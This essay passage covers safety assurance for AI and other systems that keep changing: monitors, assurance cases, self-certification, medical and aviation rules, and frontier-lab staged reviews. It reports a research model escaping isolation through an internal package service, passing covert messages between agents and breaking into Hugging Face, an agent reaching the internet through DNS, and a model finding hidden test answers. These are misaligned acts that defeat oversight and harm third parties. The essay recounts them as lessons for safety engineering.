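A monitor that calculates correctly can still fail if its inputs are wrong. If a car's monitor gets its distances from the same learned vision system that steers the car, and that system mistakes a white wall for the sky, both the monitor and the steering will treat the road as clear. Giving the monitor a separate radar would help. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the safety case for a Simplex design must examine everything the design's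 parts share, including sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. An agent that uses one language model both to write patches and to detect bad ones has the same weakness.

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A ground vehicle can stop, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. But the X-15 had no easy fallback once it was spinning at five times the speed of sound, and an agent halfway through converting a database may be unable to stop or go back unless somebody planned for this beforehand.

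Rollback restores the software but doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. It can't recall an email or make a published password secret again, and other people may already have installed a bad release of the code library. Within the agent, a bad note may have led to new skills or training examples that remain after the note is deleted. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas a recovery must address every place where the bad influence could become active again. Even if a test shows that the monitor blocked a harmful action, the cause of that action may remain.

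Monitors can also conflict with the features they supervise. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. One feature plans the fastest route, and a safety feature makes the drone land when its battery falls below 10%. If turbulence drains the battery, the safety feature lands the drone and the organ may arrive too late for the patient. The paper proposes relaxing both features' requirements slightly, for instance by flying more slowly and lowering the landing threshold to 8%. That could save the patient, but it also reduces the safety margin. A fixed minimum for the threshold, such as 5%, would keep repeated compromises from using up the whole margin.

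## Assurance cases and rules for systems that keep changing

Tests, proofs and monitors each support a different claim about a system, and someone has to decide whether together they justify using the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. It contains claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Engineers usually split one main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly. When a component changes, they can trace which claims relied on it.

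### Which claims fall after a change

Suppose the maintenance agent's owner wants to let it upgrade databases at night without supervision. The main claim is that the agent can do this without losing data or publishing a password, and five smaller claims support it. The database skill and the job scheduler are ordinary code here, and the model has no access to the backups. The last two columns show the effects of two separate changes, a new language model and a database skill that now deletes its own backup after a successful upgrade.

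| Claim | Evidence | New language model | Revised database skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer than one upgrade in 1,000 loses data | 3,000 trial upgrades without a loss | Falls | Falls |
| 2. Once there is a backup, there is always one | Proof about the database skill and the job scheduler | Stands | Falls |
| 3. There is always time to restore the old database before 6.00 | Restoring takes 40 minutes, and a monitor stops unfinished upgrades at 5.20 | Stands | Stands |
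| 4. The agent can't publish a password | Proof that neither the model nor the code that sends data out has access to one | Stands | Stands |
| 5. An upgrade can't go seriously wrong in any other way | Review by engineers | Falls | Falls |

A claim that falls has lost its support but may still be true. The main claim needs all five, so either change leaves it unsupported for now. But the owner doesn't have to start again. The new model needs new trials (or good grounds for reusing some of the old results) and a new review, but both proofs remain valid.

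Claim 5 is the hardest to support. A new model may find a route the reviewers never considered, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it found the hidden answers in a project's version history. Harmful interactions are especially easy to leave out of an assurance case.

An aircraft accident shows how serious such an omission can be. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The duct dated from about 1969. Around 1979, engineers added a cooling unit that kept part of the ducting hot during flight. Permanent equipment for refuelling in the air followed in 1989 and added a new source of escaping fuel. The Nimrod's safety case (an assurance case about safety), prepared in the years before the accident,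 missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

### Cases that update as the system runs

An assurance case can also become outdated when no component has changed. If the agent's database grows until restoring it takes 55 minutes, claim 3 becomes false. A dynamic assurance case connects such claims to live measurements. If a trial restoration took 55 minutes, it would withdraw claim 3 until somebody moved the stopping time from 5.20 to 5.05.

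Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli set out this idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), proposing to monitor the assumptions behind a case, update confidence in its claims and respond when that confidence drops. The 2017 study of a simulated underwater vehicle automated part of this process. Engineers write most of the argument beforehand and leave gaps for evidence that depends on the configuration. When the vehicle slows down or switches on another sensor, its software fills the gaps with the results of its latest check.

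This works because the argument has the same form for every configuration on the list. If the maintenance agent writes itself a new kind of tool, the assurance case may need a claim that nobody has thought of, and new data won't supply it.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues make a related proposal. Their self-certifying system checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it, but it can't extend those limits or certify itself again. It needs a safety model, which lists the limits and assumptions from the original safety case, and a self model, which describes how each component should behave. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on others. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that reports on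 time but has lost its calibration is often harder to detect.

The main weakness of self-certification is that the system supplies part of the evidence about itself, so one fault can affect both its behaviour and its report. A self-modifying system could also change its self model, or learn to produce reports that let it keep running. The game-playing programs that Guo and colleagues studied passed their authors' tests even when they played badly. A warning from a self-certifying system is therefore worth acting on, but a clean report is weak evidence. For claim 3, the owner should take the restoration time from the backup server, not from the agent's notes.

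### Rules for medical devices, high-risk AI and aircraft

Fisher and colleagues point out that certification is a legal judgement that a system is safe enough, not a guarantee that it is safe. It also tends to assume that engineers can list the hazards beforehand and that the list will stay the same. Regulators have taken different approaches to systems that keep changing.

| Rules | What may change without new approval | Who checks | Combinations of permitted changes |
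|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Changes listed in an authorised plan | The regulator checks the plan, the manufacturer each change | The plan has to discuss them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned at the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Often the provider alone | No explicit requirement |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Nothing through learning in operation | The regulator or an approved design organisation | Earlier related changes count when the regulator classifies a major change |

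The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024, then reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer tests each update and keeps records that inspectors can ask to see, but FDA staff don't examine the update before release.

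A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which led to this approach, gives the example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, so a version with fewer false alarms and no loss of sensitivity needs no new review. If the manufacturer then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes in advance, it has to go back to the FDA before claiming this, because the plan didn't cover it.

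The FDA guidance is the most explicit of the three about interactions. The agency asks manufacturers to discuss each change separately, how one change affects another, and the effect of all the changes together. Five optional changes allow 32 versions of the device. Read literally, the guidance covers the five single changes, the ten pairs and the full set of five, but not the ten sets of three or the five sets of four. That may be enough for conventional devices, since tests of pairs could have detected the flaws behind nearly all the recalls Kuhn and colleagues analysed. It's less reassuring for learned components, because each round of retraining produces a different model rather than simply turning a change on or off. A plan may also allow copies in different hospitals to change differently, so many versions could be in use at once.

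The law also limits gradual decline across products. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has such a plan, it must use the version from before any of the planned changes, so a series of small losses can't lower the standard for the next device.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider didn't plan it at the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

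A program that ranks job applicants might retrain every month on data about the people employers hired. If the provider documented the monthly retraining and how it would keep the program compliant, the new versions need no new assessment. Using the program to decide promotions as well would require one, because that would change its purpose. The program's rankings also influence who gets hired, and those hires become its next training data. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs in this way. The rule fits the recruitment program well, but it is less suited to the maintenance agent's note about installing packages from the local disk, which was accurate when the agent wrote it and became harmful only later.

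For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Nobody outside the company has to approve the list of planned changes in advance, whereas the FDA does review such lists. The provider also has to monitor the system after release and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But the Act doesn't explicitly require an analysis of how several planned changes to the same system combine. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

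European aviation guidance is the strictest about learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, in its second issue of March 2024, covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. It would not cover NASA's experimental F-15, whose neural networks adapted during flight. A developer can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the result as a change to the aircraft's design. Under the general rules for design changes, approved design organisations can approve minor changes themselves, while the agency approves most major ones. When the agency decides whether a major change is significant, it considers the change together with earlier relevant changes to the same design.

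Freezing the model prevents the aircraft from learning to compensate for damage, which was much of the reason for NASA's experiments.

### Staged reviews at OpenAI

Developers of the most capable AI models largely write their own rules for moving from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

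OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The evidence for safety also has to change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model's own dispositions to prevent harm. When staff use the model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so the safety case can no longer rest on isolation. OpenAI then relies more on tests of the model's behavior, including tests that recreate past coding jobs.

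Isolation failed twice in 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July a research model wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, using it as a message board for agents that were supposed to be separate. It also used the service to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

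In an assurance case, "the model has no internet access" would be a claim much like the agent's claim 4, and the case would have to list both services among the components that claim relied on. Each service had a legitimate purpose, so an engineer who checked only whether it did its job could easily have missed the problem. The number of agents makes this kind of check harder. OpenAI says the research stage needs strict controls partly because research setups are unusually large, and cites the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those agents form about 50 million pairs.

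The staged review applies when a model moves to wider use. Adding a memory or a tool to a model that staff already use doesn't move it to a new stage, so the staged review alone wouldn't catch a harmful combination that resulted.

The company also makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee seems to have had some effect, since Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, testifying that it had twice formally requested a delay of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, adds four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards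 and its monitoring. This partly addresses the weakness of self-certification, since some of the evidence no longer comes from the developer.

The law covers only part of this process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risks under EU and Californian law. These assessments apply to released models, but to models used internally only in some cases, where there is a risk that they will get around oversight. Yet a model that no one outside the company has used can still help build its successor.

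In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. One objection is that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late and doesn't address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which would require documentation before training continues. Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so under commercial pressure the cases could become a formality. The Nimrod's safety case failed in much this way, even though engineers understood the aircraft's parts far better than anyone understands a large language model.

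### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes a general pause but proposes legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provision in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step.

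A waiting period gives evaluators time to gather evidence, but doesn't verify anything by itself. Suppose they give the new model 1,000 realistic trial jobs a day and see no serious failure. After 14 days, they could claim with 95% confidence that it fails seriously in fewer than about one job in 4,700, and after 60 days, in fewer than one in 20,000. The trials would have to take place in an isolated environment and include the kind of research the model will do afterwards. Ordinary customer use during the wait would reveal much less about that work.

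The wait also depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. If a company made ten small improvements, each below the threshold, the tenth model could be much stronger than the first without ever triggering a wait. Lawmakers could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, committing to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), who quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the wait applies to every small improvement.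 Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both forecasts use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

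Not every use of AI in AI development needs such a limit. Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make calculations more efficient. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Jackson approaches thresholds by asking how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. It makes sense to look at the maintenance agent's configuration too. A model that edits the agent's notes under a fixed gate poses much less risk than the same model with permission to rewrite the gate and retrain itself, even though both would get the same result on a test of the model's abilities.

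### Approving each change or a range of changes

Systems that change often would hardly be able to operate if regulators had to approve every change separately. The FDA aims to complete its most common type of device review in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. At that rate, reviewing the maintenance agent's 200 proposed changes one after another would take 49 years. Reviewing them at the same time would be faster, but other pending changes might soon alter the version each reviewer was assessing.

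Delay can also be dangerous, because a patient monitor with a known security hole remains vulnerable while its manufacturer waits for permission to repair it. The FDA partly avoids this problem. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes to devices cleared through this common review, a change made only to strengthen security usually needs no new clearance if it has no other effect on the device. The same generally applies to a change that only returns the device to its last cleared specification.

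Advance approval is much quicker, but the approver has to understand the whole range of permitted changes beforehand. That's reasonable for retraining a medical model on more data of the same kind, with a fixed test and a limit on lost accuracy. It's much less reasonable for permission to "add useful skills", which covers unwritten programs and unforeseen combinations of them. A plan can also become unsound after the regulator approves it, for instance if the patients change or a different model starts to use the same skills.

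The maintenance agent's owner could use both methods. Skills without network access could be approved in advance, as could notes in a fixed form that expire after 30 days. A new language model, a change to the gate or a new link between isolated groups would need separate approval. The owner could also let the agent withdraw a faulty skill immediately and seek approval afterwards, since waiting would prolong the harm. But if that skill made the backup before each database upgrade, the owner would have to stop the upgrades too.
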